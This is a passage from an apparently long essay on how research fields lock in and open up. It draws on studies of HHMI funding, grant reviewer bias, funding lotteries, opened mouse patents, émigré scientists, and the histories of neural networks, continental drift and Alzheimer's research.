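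The main doubt about all this is that the people appointed might have done something new on any grant. Universities nominate candidates, and a panel of eminent scientists reads their plans closely and may recognise who is about to do new work. Weighting can't remove this problem, because it uses only what appears in the data. The economists also had no information on the runners-up, who would have made the best comparison. They reply that similar panels choose the prizewinners, and that the two groups' work was about equally novel beforehand. These points reduce the doubt but don't remove it.

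Even if the programme did cause the difference, it is hard to know which part of it did. Hughes investigators had generous budgets as well as freedom, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They also received detailed criticism from eminent reviewers and attracted talented trainees. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prizewinners trained 90. Money explains the change of topics less easily, since a richer laboratory could do more of the same work. The study is fairly good evidence for the effect of the whole package on exceptional scientists, but poor evidence about what would happen if a funder only lengthened its grants.

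When Hughes investigators applied to the NIH, its reviewers scored their applications worse than the prizewinners', at 178 against 162 on a scale where 100 is best and 500 worst. The reviewers may have disliked exploratory work, or scientists with secure funding may have put less effort into their applications.

### What reviewers mark down

Boudreau and colleagues tested reviewers in a real competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and gave each 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reading them.

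Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between a proposal and a reviewer by comparing the proposal's keywords with those on the reviewer's own papers. The most distant reviewers scored a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones did, a third of the standard deviation of all the scores. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this effect is causal. If reviewers were promoting their own specialties, one would expect the closest ones to give higher scores. The researchers think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

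The researchers counted a proposal as novel if many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A linear fit that controls for factors such as topic, length and the author's record puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel. But this result rests on only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, and because novelty can't be assigned at random, the most novel proposals may really have been worse.

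Reviewers whose expertise was far from a proposal's topic penalised novelty about as much as reviewers who worked close to it. A funder who brought in outsiders would therefore see higher scores for proposals in general, with no particular advantage for new ideas.

NIH committees know who the applicants are, and being close to a reviewer seems to help an applicant there. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The details here come from Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which used almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

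NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Everyone cites good applicants more, so to control for quality, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the quality of the application. The study of star deaths found that committees seldom include a field's star, but ordinary members also favour applicants whose work they have cited.

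Close reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. In the draft, treating their favoured applicants as strangers would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%. The published estimate is around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The published abstract states only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

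Li measured quality mainly by later citations, but researchers in a locked-in field would go on citing work that follows the usual approach. Reviewers from that field would predict those citations well, and so would look well informed even if the approach were poor.

The NIH expects so much preliminary evidence that scientists often apply with nearly finished work, which they publish whether or not they get the grant. Only because of this could Li measure the quality of rejected applications, by matching their titles to the published papers. A scientist who must have most of the results before the money arrives can't easily use it to try something new, although she may divert some of it to her next project, much as Capecchi did.

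Li's results seem to conflict with those of the medical school experiment, but the review conditions differed. Reviewers in the experiment scored anonymous ideas alone, while those Li studied met in a room and could argue for people whose work they knew and used. Reviewers may well be hard on the details of research close to their own and still want their specialty to get funding.

Reviewers also change their scores in response to other reviewers' scores. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal on a scale of 1 to 8 or 1 to 9, reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then revise their own. Compared with reviewers who were shown scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while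 those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

This difference is less certain than it looks. A reviewer who has already given a very high score can hardly see higher ones, so the fairest comparison uses only middling scores, where colleagues' scores could be either higher or lower. In that comparison, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the researchers compared the same reviewer's responses to different proposals. Reviewers clearly follow their colleagues, and they probably follow criticism somewhat more readily than praise.

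Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 6, 6 and 6, and another 9, 6 and 3, so both average 6. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and react as in the full sample, the 9 becomes 8.24 and the 3 becomes 3.45, and the second proposal's average falls to 5.9. A drop this small would matter only near the funding line, but at a 10% success rate many good proposals are near it. The experiment did not test whether novel proposals lose more than others, but they would if they divide reviewers more.

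### The price of changing direction

Reviewers can choose only among the proposals they receive, but a funder who wants different ones can offer money for a particular topic. The NIH does this through "requests for applications". In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He looked at whether scientists applied to each request, how close it was to their earlier work and how much money it offered. He also adjusted for competition, because requests that offer more money attract more applicants, and ignoring this would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

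Whether scientists applied for a grant depended far more on how similar their work was to the call than on the money offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding shifts the similarity of the work a scientist will take on by only about 1%.

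The abstract of a 2018 draft paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits the dollar figure and mentions only a substantial amount of funding.

These are the same kind of switching costs that keep railways to their gauge, here measured for scientists. They don't show that the scientists are studying the wrong topics. Myers finds that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra expense. Scientists who win the grants also tend to stay with their new direction, so a funder might not have to keep paying for the move.

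Switching costs can even protect variety in research. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists put too little effort into technologies that nobody wants yet, because a rival will probably have overtaken their work by the time demand arrives. If everyone could change topics easily, unfashionable topics might lose all their researchers. Specialists who can't easily switch keep working on these topics, which benefits everyone else if demand later shifts there.

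Funders who want to widen a field, including the few who pay for alignment research, would probably spend less to steer newcomers than established researchers, because newcomers have less expertise to give up.

### Changing how funders choose

Reformers have proposed cheaper changes than copying the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and some funders have tried them. It is easier to show that these changes are fairer or save money than to show that they affect what scientists study.

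Removing names from proposals should make it harder for reviewers to favour people they know, the kind of bias that Li found, but it is unlikely to help novel proposals much. Reviewers in the medical school experiment gave the most novel fifth of proposals lower scores even though they did not know who had written them. Lane's reviewers followed the other reviewers even though they knew neither the applicants nor each other.

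Another idea is the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer approve one project, even if she gives it a 9 and her colleagues give it a 3. Suppose each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of finding a certain proposal the best she has read. The chance that at least one of them does is 65%, even if the proposal's average score is mediocre. But reviewers could also use their tickets on their own specialties, and Li's results suggest that some would. The American think tank IFP proposes that the NIH test golden tickets by giving them to randomly chosen committees and tracking how novel and influential their projects turn out to be. It also wants American agencies to set up units with the authority to run such experiments, and points to the Metascience Unit that Britain created in 2024.

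Dividing the budget into many small grants would let more people try things. It might not reduce output much, since Azoulay and colleagues mention research in which extra money from standard NIH grants had only a small effect on citations, often too small to distinguish from zero. The bandit models also support small grants, because in them a field is less likely to abandon a good approach if several groups test it separately. But the Hughes investigators had large budgets and many years to work, and Myers's estimates suggest that a small sum will not get an established scientist to change topics. Small grants therefore seem best suited to newcomers and to quick tests by people who already have the necessary skills.

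The most radical of these proposals is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and grants are drawn at random from the rest. Supporters argue that this would save researchers thousands of hours writing applications and would stop insiders from favouring their own. The loss of quality might be small. Lab Manager reports a study of NIH grants in which reviewers could separate the top 20% from those below the middle, but their ranking within the top 20% hardly predicted which projects would be cited most.

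Whether a lottery helps new ideas depends on how many proposals enter it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals. Reviewers rank one highly novel proposal in the top 20 and five more between 21st and 50th. Funding by rank would support one of the six. A lottery among the top 50 would give each a 40% chance and support 2.4 of them on average. A lottery that only broke ties around 20th place would change very little, and neither lottery would fund a novel proposal ranked 80th.

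The Swiss National Science Foundation has let its panels draw lots since 2021, but only between proposals near the funding line that they cannot otherwise separate. In 2022, the British Academy began a trial in which every application for its small research grants that met the quality standard went into a draw. The British system gives unusual proposals a much better chance than the Swiss one does, but its grants are worth at most £10,000. That can pay for a side project, but it is far too little to make an established researcher change fields if Myers's estimates are anywhere near right.

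Lotteries also create the comparison group that the Hughes study lacked, because the losers of a draw differ from the winners only by chance. This may matter more than the hours lotteries save. A funder could follow both groups and compare their keywords before and after, as Azoulay and his coauthors did, without having to guess what a panel had seen in the people it chose. If lottery winners pull ahead as slowly as the Hughes investigators did, a draw held in 2022 would not show an effect on influential work until about 2026 or 2027.

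## Do new people and open tools start new lines of research?

A funding lottery can help only people who apply, and outsiders may never apply if a field's tools are hard to get or its jobs are already taken. Economists have studied several cases in which access to a field changed suddenly, for reasons that had little to do with the progress of its research. Easier access to laboratory mice and the arrival of refugee chemists both brought many new people into research. But when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States, their work largely replaced that of Americans.

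### Mice that became easier to get

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. The Cre-lox method switches a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and the Onco method inserts genes that cause cancer. Scientists who made such mice could share them only under DuPont's licence. A 2008 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* explains that the licence required a fee and annual reports to DuPont on the experiments, and gave the company a claim on any commercial product that followed.

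DuPont dropped these terms for academic users of Cre-lox mice in July 1998, after negotiations with the NIH, and did the same for Onco mice a year later. Knock-out mice, in which researchers delete a gene, had been openly available all along. Mario Capecchi helped develop the method, and the University of Utah did not enforce its patent on it.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the knock-out mice as a comparison group. Each type of mouse has an article that first described it, which later users normally cite. The study tracked citations to these articles for 130 types of mouse covered by the agreements and 2,041 others, nearly all of them knock-out mice. It used difference-in-differences to compare how citations changed in the two groups, allowing about two years for new experiments to be published.

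Citations to the newly opened mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The table separates people, places and subjects newly linked to each mouse from those already linked to it.

| Citations to the opened mice | New to the mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Senior authors | 38% | 13% |
| Institutions | 27% | 13% |
| Journals | 38% | 20% |
| Subject keywords | 26% | slight fall |

The 13% rise among returning senior authors and the slight fall in old keywords could both be due to chance. The overall effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later.

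Research on a mouse strain normally becomes more repetitive in the years after the strain is first described. In the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a chart of mice first described between 1992 and 1994 shows new keywords becoming steadily rarer in research on knock-out mice, but more common in research on the opened mice after the agreements.

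A fixed cost of access discourages speculative projects most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful project is worth 100 and the mouse costs 20. A project with a 60% chance of success gains 40 on average, but one with a 10% chance loses 10. If the mouse costs only 2, both are worth trying.

"New" here means new to a particular mouse, so a geneticist who had used knock-out mice for years would count as a new author the first time she cited a Cre-lox mouse. If many people switched mice, genetics as a whole gained less variety than the table suggests. The timing of the agreements seems to have surprised researchers. Murray and colleagues found no significant rise in citations beforehand, but with only 130 opened mice, their year-by-year estimates are imprecise.

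The version published in 2016 reports that inventors made no fewer mice, even though they could no longer charge for them.

### Chemists who fled to the United States

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. German and Austrian universities eventually dismissed 93 chemists, about 17% of the total, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines what happened to American patents in the émigrés' fields by comparing 60 patent classes in which at least one émigré had a patent with 106 in which only other German chemists did.

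In the average émigré class, American inventors received 149 patents a year before 1933 and 287 a year afterwards. In the average comparison class, they received 218 and then 249. These counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. After adjusting for differences such as the age of each class, Moser and colleagues attribute 75 extra patents per class per year to the émigrés, a 31% increase.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists looked at where the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to choose topics for their prospects in America. When the economists used those fields to predict where the émigrés would work, they got a larger estimate, 71%. But the yearly estimates become much less certain if the economists allow each class its own earlier trend, and they say that their baseline may be too high. The article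 published in 2014 keeps the 31% figure. The evidence that the émigrés increased American patenting is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

The growth came from inventors who were new to these fields. About 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class than expected, a rise of 35%. Three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so most had not moved over from a neighbouring branch of chemistry. Among 210,410 inventors with patents from before 1933, those who had worked mostly in émigré fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent.

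Some of the newcomers worked with the émigrés directly. The émigrés' 47 co-inventors had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in émigré fields. This comparison exaggerates the émigrés' influence, because many co-inventors were probably too young to have patented before 1933. The overall effect was slow and peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s.

In the study of star deaths, outsiders entered a subfield after its leading scientist died, while in the émigré study they entered after leading scientists arrived. Both findings can hold if a leader's effect depends on how established the field already is. American universities seem to have accepted émigrés mainly in fields where American invention was weak, so the newcomers had few established experts to challenge, whereas the stars who died had often led their subfields for years.

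### Mathematicians who needed the same jobs

Soviet mathematicians worked for decades almost cut off from the West. The authorities opened letters they sent abroad and required special permission to publish there, and Soviet and American mathematicians increasingly specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

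After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) followed 29,392 American mathematicians and measured how closely each person's earlier research topics matched those of Soviet mathematicians.

The émigrés and visitors brought new knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he asked a Soviet visitor. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

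Even so, Americans who worked on Soviet topics published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that a mathematician whose topics matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose topics were unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in that time. But hardly anyone matched perfectly, and even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet pattern was 0.63. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be about a sixth of the average.

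Americans whose research topics were similar to those of Soviet researchers also became less likely to write an exceptional paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost output, but there is no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

Borjas and Doran conclude that competition for jobs and for journal space both mattered. In 1991–92, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in mathematics, and unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12%. Readers' attention was also limited, much as in the crowded fields Chu and Evans describe. The émigrés were also strong competitors, averaging 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008.

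Later work by Borjas and Doran, which Moser and colleagues mention, found that American mathematicians switched away from Soviet topics to avoid the competition. This hurt many of them, but it need not have narrowed mathematics. The country gained experts in topics that few Americans had worked on, and some of the people they displaced took their skills to other topics. We can't tell from paper counts whether American mathematics became more varied.

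### Why chemistry grew and mathematics did not

Established researchers gained little in either field. Chemistry attracted a new group of Americans, whereas in mathematics the émigrés' papers mostly replaced papers by Americans.

Chemistry probably had more room for newcomers. Patents aren't limited in number the way journal pages are, and chemists could work for companies such as Kodak, while research mathematicians depended heavily on university posts. The émigré chemists also received only about ten patents a year even at their most productive, far too few to crowd anyone out, while Soviet émigrés came to write about 12% of the papers published in the United States in the ten most Soviet-style fields. With only two cases, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the supply of jobs and how much from the number of arrivals.

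Whether newcomers kept their own methods does not explain the difference. The mathematicians largely kept to their specialties, writing less than 4% of the papers in American-style fields. They already had reputations when they arrived, so they did not need to adopt American topics to be taken seriously.

### When scientists lose access to foreign work

Soviet mathematicians had something different to offer partly because they had been isolated, and in the simplest bandit models a group with fewer links is more likely to find the better approach. Keeping some researchers apart may therefore help a field, but isolation also left Soviet mathematics weak in some areas. An American panel reported in 1961 that no significant work in algebraic geometry had ever come from the Soviet Union.

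The First World War provides a broader test because it cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, and a boycott of scientists from the defeated side prolonged the break. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and introduced fewer new scientific terms.

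New terms are a crude measure of new ideas, but they should have become more common if isolation quickly made research more original. In the bandit models, everyone knows which approaches are available and lacks only other people's results, but the war also kept scientists from learning about new approaches. Isolation may eventually produce a distinctive school, as it did in Moscow, but scientists can lose a great deal in the meantime.

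### When newcomers widen a field

Outsiders may think of things that insiders miss. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which carpenters, roofers and inline skaters suggested improvements to safety equipment. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' equipment than for its own. But the paper also cites evidence that researchers' work tends to have less impact when they move far from their expertise, an effect called the "pivot penalty".

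Their own study covers 7,106 researchers who published on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Those who did not help develop the models did more applied and cross-disciplinary work after they started working with them. This is weak evidence about outsiders who enter AI research, because the researchers in this group mostly used the models in their own fields, such as medicine or psychology. The study is also descriptive, and the researchers may have been changing direction anyway.

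Newcomers are most likely to diversify a field if they bring knowledge it lacks, can keep using that knowledge after they join, and don't have to take someone else's post to stay. The refugee chemists and the Americans who followed them met these conditions fairly well. Even brilliant newcomers will mostly crowd others out if they have the same specialty as people already in the field and the number of posts is fixed.

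None of these natural experiments shows newcomers conforming, perhaps because nearly all the people whose arrival started the change were already trained. Newcomers are more likely to conform if they learn the subject from established members and then need their approval for a first job. A physicist who moves into alignment research with her own funding is therefore less likely to conform than a recent graduate who hopes an existing team will hire her.

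Making a tool openly available avoids part of this problem. Most of the new senior authors in the mouse study already ran laboratories, with their own staff and research questions, so they could start using the mice without anyone in mouse genetics having to hire them.

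## What reopened research on neural networks, continental drift and Alzheimer's disease?

Cheaper mice broadened a line of research that nobody had rejected. A question is harder to reopen when most of a field considers it settled. Many AI researchers rejected neural networks around 1970, and most American geologists rejected continental drift in the 1920s. Both ideas eventually gained acceptance. Alzheimer's research differs because its dominant idea seems to be partly right.

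### Neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, whose strengths change during training. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, but in the 1960s most prominent AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The best-known advocate of neural networks was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built a machine called the perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what the simplest perceptrons could not do.

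The standard example has two inputs, each on or off, and the machine should output "yes" when exactly one is on. A single-layer perceptron gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the output must be "no", so the threshold can't be below zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, because either input alone should produce a "yes". But since the threshold isn't negative, the two weights together exceed it too, and the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. Researchers already knew that a second layer of units solves the problem, but they had no good way to train a network with several layers.

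Minsky and Papert's proofs in *Perceptrons* did not cover multilayer networks. Their view that work on these would be sterile was only an "intuitive judgement". Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out, though the book is often blamed for killing it. One group had moved to signal processing, and the other turned to robotics after its money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on with small grants from the US Navy's research office. A former official at the office put its grants at $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

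Researchers therefore had some good reasons to leave. Another former Navy official told Olazaran that more money would not have helped Rosenblatt much, because the hardware he needed did not exist. But the field drew a much broader conclusion than the proofs allowed. Papert later admitted that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general. Research on neural networks continued in the 1970s mainly in psychology and neuroscience, and it was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States. Olazaran names a dozen people who kept working on them, including Geoffrey Hinton.

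Interest revived in 1986, when Hinton and others popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to determine how to adjust each connection. This made it practical to train several layers, 17 years after *Perceptrons*. Then progress slowed, and researchers left again. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recalls a 2008 Princeton course that made neural networks look like a backwater.

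This second retreat looks more like justified convergence. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton says that in the 1990s other methods did as well or better on many problems and were easier for novices to use. Some also came with mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked.

Hinton kept working on neural networks in Toronto, partly with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had supported him since 1987. He and several colleagues persuaded the institute to start a programme in 2004 on learning in brains and machines (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led the programme for ten years, and its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with him. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

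The programme gave scattered believers in neural networks a reason to meet and a way to recruit students. It is hard to say how much difference it made, because Hinton also had a university post and a government grant, and Sandusky was writing for the funder about its greatest success.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

Most researchers changed their minds because of a public test. Fei-Fei Li and her team had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, by paying people online to label them, although a mentor had told her she was taking the idea too far. From 2010, teams in an annual contest trained their programs on the same set of about 1.2 million of these pictures, in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested all the programs on the same new pictures. A program got five guesses per picture and made an error only if all five were wrong.

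The winning entry in the 2010 ImageNet image-recognition contest had an error rate of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's laboratory, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%. The entries from Oxford and Xerox that year had error rates of about 27%, according to the official results in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). By 2015 another neural network had reached 3.57%, lower than a trained human's error rate of roughly 5%.

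People could see that Hinton's network had won without trusting him or sharing his taste in research. In Akerlof and Michaillat's tenure model, a test this strong would overcome a good deal of bias against the better approach.

AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, note that its design was nearly the same as that of a network LeCun built in 1989. But it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips designed for video games. Even if most researchers had believed in neural networks, they might not have produced this result much sooner with the computers and data of 1989. So lock-in doesn't explain all of the 43 years between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet, because the field spent some of them waiting for better tools.

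### How the same tests can narrow a field

Public tests had helped an unpopular approach before ImageNet. In the 1980s DARPA (formerly ARPA) wanted clearer returns on its spending and began to hold contests with a single score. One program in the first speech recognition contest, in 1987, used a statistical approach that theoretically minded linguists had called "dumb engineering", according to one of the scientists who built it. The program narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon, and a year later the statistical approach won easily.

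Koch and Peterson argue that these shared tests, called benchmarks, later narrowed machine learning. When a record score is the surest way to get a paper accepted, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. After 2012 that method was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It improved reliably with more data and computing power, which large technology companies had and universities did not. Other strengths counted for less. Papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learn from little data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these charts.

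Koch and Peterson's evidence includes 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading outlets. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013. They write that the other methods "effectively faded away", but their chart shows that researchers kept publishing about as many papers on those methods as before. The methods lost share because the field was growing so fast. This suggests that few newcomers took them up, but it doesn't look as if people abandoned good work under pressure.

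One could also call this justified convergence, since deep learning kept outperforming other methods. When two prize-winning researchers complained in 2017 that the field had become a kind of alchemy, LeCun replied that rejecting working methods just because nobody can explain them yet is like searching for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson themselves say nobody knows whether such a "monoculture" is better or worse for producing knowledge.

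I think the disagreement depends partly on how long a rival takes to mature.

An unfashionable method can prove itself on a benchmark if it already performs well enough to win. But a method that needs ten years of work first gets no credit along the way, much like the chemists' method B, which was useless with fewer than ten people. Neural networks were in that position in 2005, and research on them survived on funding that did not depend on benchmark scores.

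The field could change without established researchers dying or retiring. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They scored how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2012, researchers who scored 10 points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, so people who kept to their old methods had little early warning.

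These are correlations, and the penalty is small. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the gap in citations was about one percentile point and could easily be due to chance. Their model also shows that people stay closer to their earlier work after a productive year. They conclude that successful researchers adapted more slowly, but the model compares each person with herself in other years and combines the years before and after 2013, so the pattern may be true in any decade.

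### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He cited the matching coasts of Africa and South America and the similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists already explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and they had good objections to Wegener's theory. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent, and the measurements he relied on put Greenland's drift at metres a year, hundreds of times too fast.

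By the late 1920s most American geologists had rejected continental drift. The lack of a mechanism can't fully explain this, because they accepted that ice ages had happened without agreeing on the cause. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the earth could carry the continents. His idea was fairly close to the modern view, but it changed few minds. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the theory conflicted with American ideas of good method. Geologists were supposed to collect facts and weigh several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to be arguing for a conclusion he had already reached.

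Continental drift kept serious supporters outside the United States, including two who did not need American geologists' approval to keep their posts. Alexander du Toit, who worked in South Africa and had compared its rocks with South America's, defended the theory in a 1937 book, and Holmes included it in a widely used textbook in 1944.

The evidence that settled the debate over continental drift came largely from work with other aims. In the 1950s British physicists studying the magnetism of old rocks found that the continents must have moved relative to one another, although many geologists distrusted the measurements. Meanwhile, the US Navy paid for much of the exploration of the sea floor because it needed to operate submarines and find enemy ones. Wartime researchers had adapted magnetometers to detect submarines. Scientists later towed these instruments behind ships and found long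 magnetic stripes in the rock of the sea floor.

In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge explained the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. As lava cools, it records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards, it should carry matching stripes on each side. If it moves 4 centimetres a year, a reversal 780,000 years ago should have left a boundary about 31 kilometres from the ridge in both directions. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper.

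By 1966 a survey in the South Pacific had found almost perfectly symmetrical magnetic stripes, and their widths matched the dates of reversals worked out from lava on land. This was the kind of successful new prediction Lakatos asked for. Most earth scientists accepted moving continents within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener's proposal. Older geologists were not the last to change their minds, as the earlier evidence on Planck's principle showed.

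Military funding also came with secrecy. The Navy withheld detailed measurements of ocean depth, and Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that such secrecy held the science back.

### Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta between their brain cells, and tangles of another protein, tau, inside the cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and the other damage follows.

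Researchers had good genetic reasons to take up the amyloid hypothesis. Some families get Alzheimer's unusually early because they carry mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta is cut from, or in genes for the enzyme that cuts it. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for that protein and usually develop the disease's brain changes by middle age. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare variant that reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease.

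Other evidence fitted the amyloid theory less well. Many old people have plenty of amyloid but no dementia, and several drugs against it failed in large trials during the 2010s. Supporters replied that the trials had treated patients too late or removed too little amyloid. Critics said the field was protecting a favourite theory. In a 2019 investigation for the health news site STAT, Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen researchers, who described how believers in the theory had kept people with rival ideas from being published, funded and hired. These accounts are worth taking seriously, but nobody has run a comparison that could measure the bias.

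Funding for Alzheimer's research was concentrated on amyloid. In 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that projects mentioning amyloid received about $1.6 billion from the NIH that year, roughly half of its Alzheimer's spending. This figure overstates the amyloid hypothesis's share, since a project can mention amyloid while testing something else.

Piller's article also presented evidence that someone had manipulated images in a well-known 2006 *Nature* paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues. The paper had reported that a particular form of amyloid-beta impaired memory in rats. *Nature* retracted it in 2024, after other researchers had cited it more than 2,000 times. The genetic evidence for the amyloid hypothesis was older and did not depend on the paper, though some commentators took the episode as the hypothesis's collapse. The retraction probably took 18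 years because scientists get little credit for checking each other's results.

By then, the hypothesis had passed a harder test. A trial gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's either lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, or a placebo. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points on the placebo. That is 27% less decline, or very roughly a five-month delay. Donanemab, a similar drug, had a comparable effect. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice such a small difference. Scans also showed brain swelling in about one in eight patients on lecanemab and one in four on donanemab.

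Removing amyloid helps patients a little, at least when treatment starts early. The benefit is larger than critics of the amyloid hypothesis would have predicted, but much smaller than one would hope for if amyloid were all that mattered. The hypothesis could be partly right and still have received more than its share of the field's money.

The field has since become more varied. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues, who review Alzheimer's drug trials each year, counted 138 drugs in 182 trials at the start of 2025. Fewer than one in five of the drugs mainly targeted amyloid, and about as many targeted inflammation. Failed amyloid trials and increased funding probably both contributed to this change. The NIH's yearly spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $0.6 billion in 2015 to more than $3.5 billion in 2023, so the agency could fund new ideas without cutting old ones.

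At the start of 2026, companies and public funders were funding research on many possible mechanisms of Alzheimer's disease, but so far only drugs that target amyloid have slowed the disease in large trials. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain, had failed to slow it in two trials with about 3,800 people.

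### What the cases share

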